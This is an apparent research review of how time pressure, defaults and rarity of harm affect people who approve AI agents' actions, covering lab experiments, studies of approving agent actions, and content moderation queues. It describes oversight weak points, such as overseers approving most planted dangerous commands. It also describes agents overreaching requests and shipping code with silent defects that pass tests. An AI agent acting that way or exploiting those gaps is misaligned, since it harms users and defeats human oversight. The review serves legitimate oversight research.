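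Most of this research gives people less time to decide. In *Fast Thought Speed Induces Risk Taking* (2012), Jesse Chandler and Emily Pronin instead changed the pace of events. In their first experiment, students read trivia statements aloud at about twice or half the normal speed. They then pumped up balloons on a screen, earning five cents per pump but losing the money if the balloon burst. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, the sample was three dozen, and the fast readers made more successful pumps but also burst more balloons.

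In the second experiment, 52 students watched film clips with fast, medium or slow cuts. Those who saw the fast cuts were more likely to say that they would soon smoke marijuana, play drinking games or have unprotected sex, and they played down the dangers.

This is the most direct evidence here that tempo itself makes people more willing to take risks, and a person watching an agent's commands scroll past may be in a similar state. But both samples were small, and the second experiment measured only what people said they would do. Mood could also explain the result, since Pronin's earlier research found that thinking fast puts people in a good mood. The students' fast pace also came from an unrelated task beforehand, whereas an overseer has to keep up with a stream of proposed actions that carry the risk themselves.

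### From gambles to harm

An overseer's decision looks most like a gamble on losses. Blocking an action usually causes a small loss, because most actions are harmless, while allowing it carries a small chance of a much larger loss. In the experiments that compared choices made with and without time pressure, people gambled on losses no more when hurried, and sometimes less. If this holds for overseers, a short decision window won't by itself make them accept more risk, and might make them accept less.

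However, the comparison depends on how the overseer sees the choice. An overseer who sees a finished task as a gain faces a choice closer to the mixed gambles, where time pressure drew people toward the possible gain. Framing may also matter, since a hurried reviewer might respond differently to a request that mentions the work an action will complete than to one that mentions the files it could delete.

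The rarest losses in the experiments by Kocher and colleagues and by Wegier and Spaniol also had a 10% chance, and participants saw the exact odds for many of the choices. An overseer may face a harm that occurs once in a hundred actions or less often, and has to estimate the chance each time. Wegier and Spaniol note that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn them from experience. A reviewer who has learned the odds by approving hundreds of harmless requests may therefore give a rare harm too little weight, however fast they work.

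Most of the laboratory subjects were students whom the experimenters assigned to time pressure. People who work under deadlines have often chosen to, and may cope better. But it is difficult to pick out people who will cope well in advance. In the Munich experiment, tests of reasoning and self-confidence, together with details such as how people used their time when unhurried, never explained more than 14% of the differences in performance under pressure. An employer who chose reviewers for their careful work when unhurried might also select the ones most likely to miss a deadline.

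The largest difference between these experiments and overseeing an automated system is who bears the risk. The subjects gambled with small sums of their own (the Americans could win or lose at most $5 on a choice), while an overseer often accepts a risk to other people. The overseer is also judging an action that a machine has already proposed, which may encourage deference to the machine.

Experiments on cooperation are slightly more relevant, because they involve other people's interests. Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who decide quickly are more generous, but later attempts to replicate the effect failed. According to Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, Tinghög and colleagues argued in 2013 that the original effect may have come from excluding the roughly half of participants who missed the time limit. Even a reliable effect would concern giving away one's own money, which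 is very different from letting a machine injure a stranger.

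## Experiments on checking a machine's advice under time pressure

An overseer starts with a machine's proposal, unlike the subjects of the gambling experiments, and agreeing is usually the quickest response. Researchers have tested how much people rely on a machine's advice and whether they rely on it more when short of time.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Overestimates can be dangerous because a genetic test may miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells. The participants first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

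The usual measure of reliance in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has moved half of the way, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The result can fall outside that range if someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, so Rosbach and colleagues used a version that cannot:

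reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Participants relied on the AI more with the countdown (average reliance 0.54) than without it (0.48; p = 0.017). More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

It is much less clear whether the countdown made people defer more to wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which a participant working alone had correctly placed a sample above or below 25% tumour cells, a cutoff for one kind of DNA sequencing, and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Participants gave less weight to AI estimates that were worse than their own (0.30) than to better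 ones (0.74). Rosbach and colleagues did not report whether the countdown changed the weight given to the worse ones.

The rise in reliance may have been sensible. Participants working alone were wrong by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's errors were independent of theirs and as large as their own errors without the countdown, the most accurate weighted average of the two estimates would give the AI a weight of 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. That increase is as large as the one Rosbach and colleagues found. Part of the increase they found could also come from how reliance was measured. If participants had the countdown for the same images in both rounds, as the design suggests, their first estimates for those images were less precise. A less precise first estimate tends to lie further from the final one, which raises the reliance score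 even if nobody defers more to the AI.

### Following advice that is wrong

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence about bad advice. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best medicine that would still work 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In one experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, about half of them with a timer set to a suggested 60 seconds per alien. The timer turned red when the 60 seconds ran out, but nothing else happened.

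The table shows the averages without the timer and then with it. A second-best medicine earned half a point.

| When the AI gave its advice | Score per alien | Seconds per alien | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before the person answered | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person answered | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

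When the advice came first, the timer made people follow bad advice much more often (p = 0.008). This harm barely showed in their scores, because the AI was usually right and hurried people did badly without it.

Deference may explain only part of the increase. The hurried participants without advice scored much lower, so some of those with advice may have tried to check it and failed to find the mistake. In oversight, such failures would count as poorer discrimination.

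Swaroop and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. The timer increased how often people followed bad advice only from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. People who had already worked with the timer kept up their fast pace after it disappeared, which probably made the two kinds of block more alike. The pathologists also worked under both conditions, so the same carryover could have reduced the effect of their countdown. If real overseers carry their habits over in this way, they won't return to careful checking when a quiet hour follows a busy one.

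### When agreeing with the machine gives better results

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Participants depended on the aid more when they were under time pressure. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not.

Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain how time pressure can improve performance. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried operators tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. The aid in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in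 a target identification task*, a follow-up with 72 students, was right 95% of the time.

Whether checking a machine's advice improves accuracy depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose a reviewer overrules half of the machine's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the machine is right 95% of the time, then in every hundred cases the reviewer corrects 2.5 errors and introduces 4.75, so agreeing every time would be more accurate. If the machine is right only 70% of the time, the reviewer corrects 15 errors and introduces 3.5, so checking improves accuracy.

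How easily the reviewer can see the machine's errors also matters. With the machine that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who still caught half of the errors but overruled only 1% of the right answers would improve on the machine, introducing fewer than one new error per hundred cases.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which suits target practice better than oversight. With the original reviewer and the 95% machine, checking becomes worthwhile once a harmful action is more than 1.9 times as bad as a needless stop. When an agent might delete a database, the harmful action is usually far worse than that. An overseer who approves everything from an agent whose actions are harmless 99% of the time will be right 99% of the time and prevent no harm. The finding by Rice and colleagues is therefore a good reason to let a reliable machine act without a reviewer when its mistakes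 would be minor, but it gives little reason to hurry reviewers when mistakes would be serious.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, did not find the same benefit. They gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure never improved overall performance, even with a highly reliable aid, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

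In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians on simulated emergencies in which injured children might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Under a time limit, the clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with AI information and recommendations than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The experiment had no condition without a time limit, so it can't show whether time pressure made them defer more to the AI.

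### Whether the advice comes first

Rieger and Manzey also varied whether the advice came before or after people inspected the luggage. When it came before, time pressure worsened performance with or without an aid. When it came after, time pressure worsened performance only for people who had no aid.

Hurried people seem to stay close to whatever they considered first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two studies that fit this pattern. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showed participants an AI's prediction at the start of the task, and those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues (2023) asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's answer.

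Overseers of an AI agent normally see the agent's proposal first, as in the study by Rastogi and colleagues, so time pressure is likely to push them towards accepting it. Asking overseers for their own judgment first might help, but like other forced pauses it takes time. In the alien experiment, hurried people took 55 seconds per case when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 41 seconds when they saw the advice first.

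### An hour or four hours to write a program

Time pressure can also affect reliance over much longer periods. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, hired 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and keystrokes, divided the work into steps, and had a language model estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. They then calculated

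offloading score = (steps without AI − actual steps) / steps without AI

A developer who took 60 steps and would otherwise have needed 100 scores 0.40. The average score was 0.45 for developers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions with it and rejected it in 16%, compared with 12% and 23% for those with four hours.

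This experiment is weaker evidence about tempo than it looks. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance, and were testing whether their new measure would detect the increase. Older measures did not differ significantly between the one-hour and four-hour groups. For example, the share of code that came from the AI was 15% with one hour and 5% with four (p = 0.072). They also did not measure how often developers accepted faulty code. Developers with a quarter of the time have good reason to delegate more, and could do so without accepting more mistakes.

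### Raising the stakes

If hurried people defer because checking takes effort, they might check more when the stakes are higher. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested the effect of stakes on 52 people who had no time limit. They diagnosed an imaginary disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong about 12 of the 40 pictures. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%, and told the other group that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

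People in the high-stakes group spent longer on each AI-assisted diagnosis, but they made more mistakes on the pictures the AI got wrong. Agreeing with the AI every time would have made them 70% accurate, which was too low to keep any of the bonus under the rules they had read.

Extra time appeared to help only when the stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, people whose first answer was right were more likely to keep it despite wrong advice if they took longer. Johnson's estimates imply almost no such relationship in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who could not verify their own judgment may have deferred under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility.

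Higher stakes don't always have this effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake made people who had the AI's advice more likely to override it and more accurate. The results may differ because of whether people could check the answer, though the two studies differ in other ways too. A longer decision window or a larger penalty for mistakes is unlikely to help overseers much if they can't tell from the request whether the action is safe.

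### The option already selected

A person can also go along with a machine by doing nothing. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, let people give ten cents to a children's cancer charity. The default was to donate for some participants, who had to act to keep the money, and to keep it for others. In three of the experiments, some participants had two seconds to decide and others had unlimited time.

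White and colleagues combined these experiments with their other studies, for a total of 2,359 people. When donating was the default, 78% of those with little time donated, compared with 61% of those with more time. When keeping the money was the default, 33% of those with little time donated, compared with 51% of those with more. The default changed the donation rate by 45 percentage points when time was short and by 10 when it was not.

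Two seconds may be too short for some people to change the selection. In one of the experiments, hurried participants took two seconds on average, the full time allowed. Two pilot studies with longer limits found no significant effect of the default. An earlier study of light bulb purchases found that the default mattered equally whether people decided in about 20 seconds or about a minute. The effect may therefore occur only when people have a few seconds to decide. It was also weaker among people who knew about the limit. In an experiment with 637 Americans, the default changed the donation rate by 46 percentage points when hurried participants knew how long they had, and by 65 when they did not.

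If overseers behave like the donors, time pressure should increase accepted harm more in veto mode than in approval mode. In veto mode, the default and the machine's proposal favour the same outcome, so both should contribute to more harm getting through when the window is very short. The default works against the proposal in approval mode.

The design of approval mode can remove this protection. If the "approve" button is already selected, so that pressing Enter is enough, the default favours the action. Many approval requests also have no time limit and hold up the work until someone answers, and approving is often the fastest way to clear them. A ten-cent donation is also very different from a dangerous command, so the size of the effect in real oversight is unknown.

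### Rare harm

Harmful actions may also be rarer in a faster system. An agent that takes a thousand routine steps an hour might do something harmful in only one of them. Rarity affects people's judgment too. In search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

Missing a larger share of harmful actions when they are rare can be a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones as well as Ana, the slow reviewer in the earlier example, and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. Even if the reviewer's pace and values stay the same, the best criterion becomes more permissive as harm becomes rarer. It catches 83% of harmful actions when half of all actions are harmful, but only 42% when one in ten is.

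Rarity can also make people stricter. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots among purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple dots blue. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Whether rarity makes an overseer miss harms or judge more strictly may depend on the kind of harm. A rare dangerous path in a long command is easy to miss, whereas a reviewer who judges how rude messages are may start to block milder ones once the worst have become rare.

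Experiments that resemble oversight often combine time pressure with rare problems to detect. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017), people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The time limit for each pair varied from ten seconds to two, and accuracy fell once it was down to about four. Participants also became more inclined to answer "same person" as the session went on, which at passport control would mean letting more impostors through. Mismatches were infrequent throughout, so the experiment can't show how much their rarity contributed to either result.

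An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of tempo from the effect of how rare harmful actions are. Each group would review 200 requests from an agent, arriving every five or every twenty seconds, with 2% or 20% of them for harmful actions. If only tempo matters, the fast groups will do worse than the slow ones by the same amount at both rates of harmful requests. If only rarity matters, the 2% groups will differ from the 20% groups by the same amount at both speeds.

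In the evidence-gathering model, a reviewer starts closer to "allow" when harm is rare. Time pressure lowers the bound, so the reviewer decides on less evidence, and this adds more misses when the starting point already favors "allow". The model therefore predicts that time pressure will do the most damage when harm is rare, as it usually is in oversight.

Such an experiment would need many participants, because only four of the 200 requests would be harmful at a rate of 2%. All four groups should see the same harmful requests, so that differences in difficulty can't explain the results. Half of each group could review the requests without seeing the agent's assessment of whether the action is safe. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any change comes from deference to that assessment.

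Researchers could also record what people look at. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had participants uncover parts of an X-ray image with the mouse, which showed how much of it they had inspected before deciding. The same method would show whether a reviewer who approved a dangerous command hadn't read it or had read it and seen nothing wrong.

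## Controlled tests of people approving AI agents' actions

Several experiments published in 2026 test the overseer's job directly, whereas studies of gambles and machine advice test only similar tasks. The experiments give people an AI agent's work to approve, with something planted in it that a careful overseer would stop.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest of these tests in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action and let an automated classifier decide instead. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command,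 which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and both let 110 through. Testers therefore caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. (A person who saw only what the classifier had passed might behave differently.)

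Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early figure is below the 20% floor in Turan's fatigue model. Fatigue might explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command when they had seen few prompts.

The drop is also weak evidence about tempo. The test compared people who had seen different numbers of prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report how fast the prompts came or how long testers took to answer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the vendor swapped in that command after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be the fastest, and their low catch rate could reflect haste rather than the number of prompts. Random placement would rule this out, but Anthropic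 doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

Without a false-alarm rate for the testers, the drop could mean that they became more permissive or that they became worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. Suppose early testers blocked 1% of harmless commands. If later testers had only become more permissive, they would have blocked about one harmless command in 800. If they had only become worse at telling the commands apart, they would still have blocked 1%, and their d-prime would have halved from 1.4 to 0.7. The sessions must have included thousands of harmless prompts, so the vendor's records could probably show which explanation is right.

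The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who assumes a test environment contains nothing valuable has little reason to block even an obviously destructive command, because the harm (H in the threshold formula) is close to zero. That could account for much of the low catch rate. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary work, though most of those are probably safe.

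Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. At a conference the month before, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told the blogger Simon Willison that evaluations would appear within weeks and that, for the main risks, auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer. This doesn't make the result wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be chance. But the size of the gap depends on which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and Anthropic's article doesn't list them.

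### When users write the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who don't work in software. In this preregistered experiment, 113 Americans supervised a simulated personal assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond anything the user had asked for:

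- calling the airport to confirm a flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model had already decided which actions could run, and it left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the assistant to ask every time.

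The people who decided on everything approved 40.3% of the overreach they saw, and those who had the AI filter approved 46.1%. Those who wrote rules approved 66.8% and had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

Yan warns against concluding from the approval rates that writing rules makes people lax. The rule-writers saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category, which they did in 114 of their 140 rules. People who had forbidden a category never saw its actions, so the 66.8% leaves out the strictest decisions. Including the 31 cases of overreach that the rules blocked and the 15 that they allowed lowers the share that went ahead to 60%. That is still well above 40%, so the missing decisions explain only part of the difference.

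The overall difference in blocking between the rule-writers and the people who decided on everything was statistically reliable, but the difference between the rule-writers and the AI-filter group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also stresses that the three arrangements differ in when people decide, how much each decision covers, and who writes the rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of these differences made the rule-writers more permissive.

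In Yan's data, people also loosened their own limits without any time pressure. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several hypothetical cases. In 56 instances, a participant who wrote rules had said the assistant should never do something, but then chose "ask" for that category and had to decide on a matching action during the day. They approved 24 of these actions. Some may have reconsidered for good reasons once they saw the details, but a rule forbidding the actions would have blocked all 24.

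### Why people refused more often

The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action refused 60% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. The severity of the harm can't explain the gap, because an unwanted lounge pass does much less damage than a destructive command.

Anthropic's testers probably caught a smaller share of harmful actions than Yan's participants largely because they saw fewer of them. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also refused 6% of the actions that the user's requests called for, which gives a d-prime of 1.8. If one request in fifty is harmful, a reviewer who has the same d-prime and knows that rate would minimise total errors by catching only 11% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than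 Anthropic's testers caught. The testers may therefore have been no worse than Yan's participants at recognising harm. Treating misses and false alarms as equally bad would be a poor policy for dangerous commands on a real computer, but it is fairly natural in a test environment.

The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers had come to write code and the prompts interrupted them. The hypothetical cases at the start of Yan's experiment may have put people on guard too, since they closely resembled six of the seven cases of overreach. The exception was the call to the airport, and 88% of the people who decided on everything approved it. They approved only 32% of the other six. (The call may simply have seemed helpful.)

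Yan's participants could also see what each action would do, because every request described it in plain words, whereas a shell command requires more interpretation. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it matters to know what an action would do. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has built the file from raw invoice rows. The request to send it looks innocent to anyone who sees only the file name and the recipient.

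Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests. Others saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, and approved 32.5%. A quarter of the volunteers saw the same facts as the log, arranged to show what the action would lead to, and approved 24%. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

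Hossain and colleagues also report how often people refused harmless requests, so d-prime and c can be calculated from the pooled decisions. The table compares their results with those of the people in Yan's experiment who decided on everything. Times are medians for Hossain and colleagues and an average for Yan.

| Test | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | c | Time per decision |
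|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% | Not reported | – | – | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.66 | 8 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 50% | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, arranged by consequence | 50% | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

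More information made the volunteers better at recognising harmful requests and less inclined to approve requests in general. So people who catch few harmful requests when shown a bare prompt aren't necessarily careless or tolerant of harm, because the prompt may leave out what they need to know.

Reading the full log took more than twice as long as reading the short description, so a fast pace might force people to rely on the short description, with which they did worst. But time per decision is a poor guide to decision quality when the requests differ. Yan's participants took half as long as the volunteers with the short description and were still better at telling good actions from bad ones.

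Yan's results also give little support to the idea that fewer prompts make people stricter. People with the AI filter answered ten prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight, yet they approved slightly more overreach. Their prompts included a larger share of doubtful actions, which may explain the extra time. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes is also probably too few to tire anyone.

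### Defects that pass the tests

An overseer may also have to judge finished work that shows no sign of a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

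Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. People who knowingly accept a risk should have some doubt about the result, so this looks much more like poor discrimination than a high acceptance threshold.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, such as by running the code on an example or asking the agent to look for errors. But a check aimed at the requirements produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those, participants failed to see what the evidence meant. Stakes may have affected how thoroughly they checked. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

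Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Anyone who finds a defect then has to fix it, so this difference doesn't show that slower work finds more defects. Participants were not typing for about 62% of the time (very roughly 6.7 minutes) when they resolved the defect and about 43% (very roughly 2.5 minutes) when they didn't. Most of the extra time therefore wasn't spent typing. They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to make the repair.

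Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since those 11 tasks came from only six people. The pattern is also doubtful because participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure. If extra care had simply worn off after a success, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. One correct task might have made people less careful than they were at the start, but chance or the particular six people seem at least as likely to explain the drop.

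Participants improved over the session, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their results for the first half. Anthropic's testers got worse over time, and approving the dangerous command had no consequence that might have alerted them. Feedback could explain the difference, but practice could also explain the improvement, and writing correct code is a different task from answering permission prompts.

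After the feedback, people's confidence didn't match their results noticeably better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test of a new way to display what an agent had done and assumed. With the new display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### No direct test of an agent's speed

No published experiment seems to have varied how fast an AI agent acts or asks for approval and then measured how much harm people let through. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should choose when an agent pauses, so that people can still influence important decisions. It proposes future work comparing constant monitoring, pauses before important steps and review afterwards. That comparison would vary when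 people intervene rather than how fast requests arrive.

The closest test of speed is *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which delayed a chatbot's answers by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Longer delays raised the share of users who said they noticed one from 27% to 82%, but people used the chatbot in much the same way. They judged the fastest answers less thoughtful, according to the summary in *Worth the Wait?* (2026). If this carried over to agents, overseers might be more suspicious of fast ones. But *Worth the Wait?* also cites research in which people considered an algorithm's slower predictions less accurate and relied on them less. In any case, the chatbot's users had no dangerous actions to stop.

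Other experiments have a short decision window or something close to veto mode, but keep the pace the same for everyone. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about moral responsibility, participants watched a drone's flight and, when a critical situation arose, had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent carry out tasks on screen. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement. The study compared these people with others who did the tasks themselves.

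*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported AI agent failures, includes extreme cases in which an agent completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. These cases provide no evidence about risk tolerance, because no one had a chance to accept or refuse the harm.

Anthropic's vendor may already have the data for a first look at tempo. If it recorded when each prompt appeared and when the tester answered, an analyst could compare testers who had seen the same number of prompts at different speeds. This would separate speed from the number of prompts, but it couldn't prove that speed causes misses, because fast testers may be less careful to begin with.

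## Studies of content moderation queues

Content moderators, who decide which posts a social media platform should remove, have long checked machines' output at a fast pace for a living. Studying them can offer evidence about the effects of years of such work, which experiments lasting an hour or two can't show. Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo, in *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, cite an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide.

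Moderation software usually flags posts as possibly harmful, and the moderator decides whether each flag is correct. A miss is a harmful post that stays up, and a false alarm is a harmless post that the moderator removes. Deferring to the software therefore tends to produce false alarms, whereas deferring to an AI agent when approving its actions produces misses.

### How a queue works

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual process. Software compares each new post with a database of known prohibited material, blocks any match and publishes the rest, typically within seconds. Later, another user may report a published post, or a classifier (an AI system that estimates how likely a post is to break the rules) may flag it. Some platforms let the classifier remove a post when that estimate is high enough.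 Most other suspect posts join a queue and stay visible until a moderator reaches them, so this process is close to veto mode.

Software also ranks the queue. Meta, for example, ranks posts by how likely they are to break the rules, how severe the harm would be and how fast they are spreading. According to *QUEST* (2021), which describes Facebook's system, the company relies on people for ambiguous content that computers can't classify reliably. As classifiers improve, the posts left for people should therefore get harder, and a fixed time per post will be less likely to be enough.

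The moderator removes the post, leaves it up or, on some platforms, makes it less visible, which moderators call de-ranking. The next post then appears. Managers record how long each decision takes, and auditors review a sample of decisions again. Some auditors also slip posts with known answers into the queue, as TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* explains. (TSPA is the Trust & Safety Professional Association, the moderation industry's professional body.)

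Spence and colleagues report that moderators must be "accurate" 95% of the time, which means agreeing with a manager or another assessor. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) notes that many audits also involve human error and subjective measures, so the assessor can be wrong too. A moderator who wants to keep the job therefore has an incentive to predict what the assessor will think, even when that differs from their own judgment.

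Like overall accuracy, a target for overall agreement can hide rare harms. A moderator could ignore one kind of harm that makes up less than 5% of the queue and still meet the target if they judged everything else correctly.

### Nineteen seconds per item

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas conducted in-depth interviews with 16 content moderators in India and watched some of them work over a shared screen. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about 19 seconds for each if they take no breaks. At that volume, the 95% accuracy target would allow 75 mistakes a day if assessors checked every item. One freelance moderator's work group received a message saying that anyone who couldn't complete their targets could leave.

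The moderators often chose whichever action took the least time. In their summary for general readers, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*, Chatterjee and colleagues describe a 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian platform. Removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while de-ranking took four, so to save time she skipped items the system had marked for de-ranking. Impersonations and similar content therefore often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them.

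Extra steps led to misses when moderators skipped an item, but they could also lead to too much removal. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove problematic content altogether because de-ranking it took longer.

Haste also made moderators defer to the software. A supervisor told one moderator to make sure no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile, and researchers watched the moderator delete them without considering the context. Over time, moderators reduced long guidelines to a short list of clear violations they could remember. These lists work like preset limits, except that the moderators wrote them to save time, and they are unlikely to include harms that need interpretation.

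This is good evidence of how moderators save time, partly because the researchers saw some of the shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that speed causes the shortcuts, because all the moderators worked under targets and many also had low pay, little training and insecure jobs. Chatterjee and colleagues name process optimisation as only one of four influences on a decision, alongside pattern recognition, personal perceptions and knowledge shared among colleagues. Sixteen interviews also can't show how common a shortcut is or how many wrong decisions result from it.

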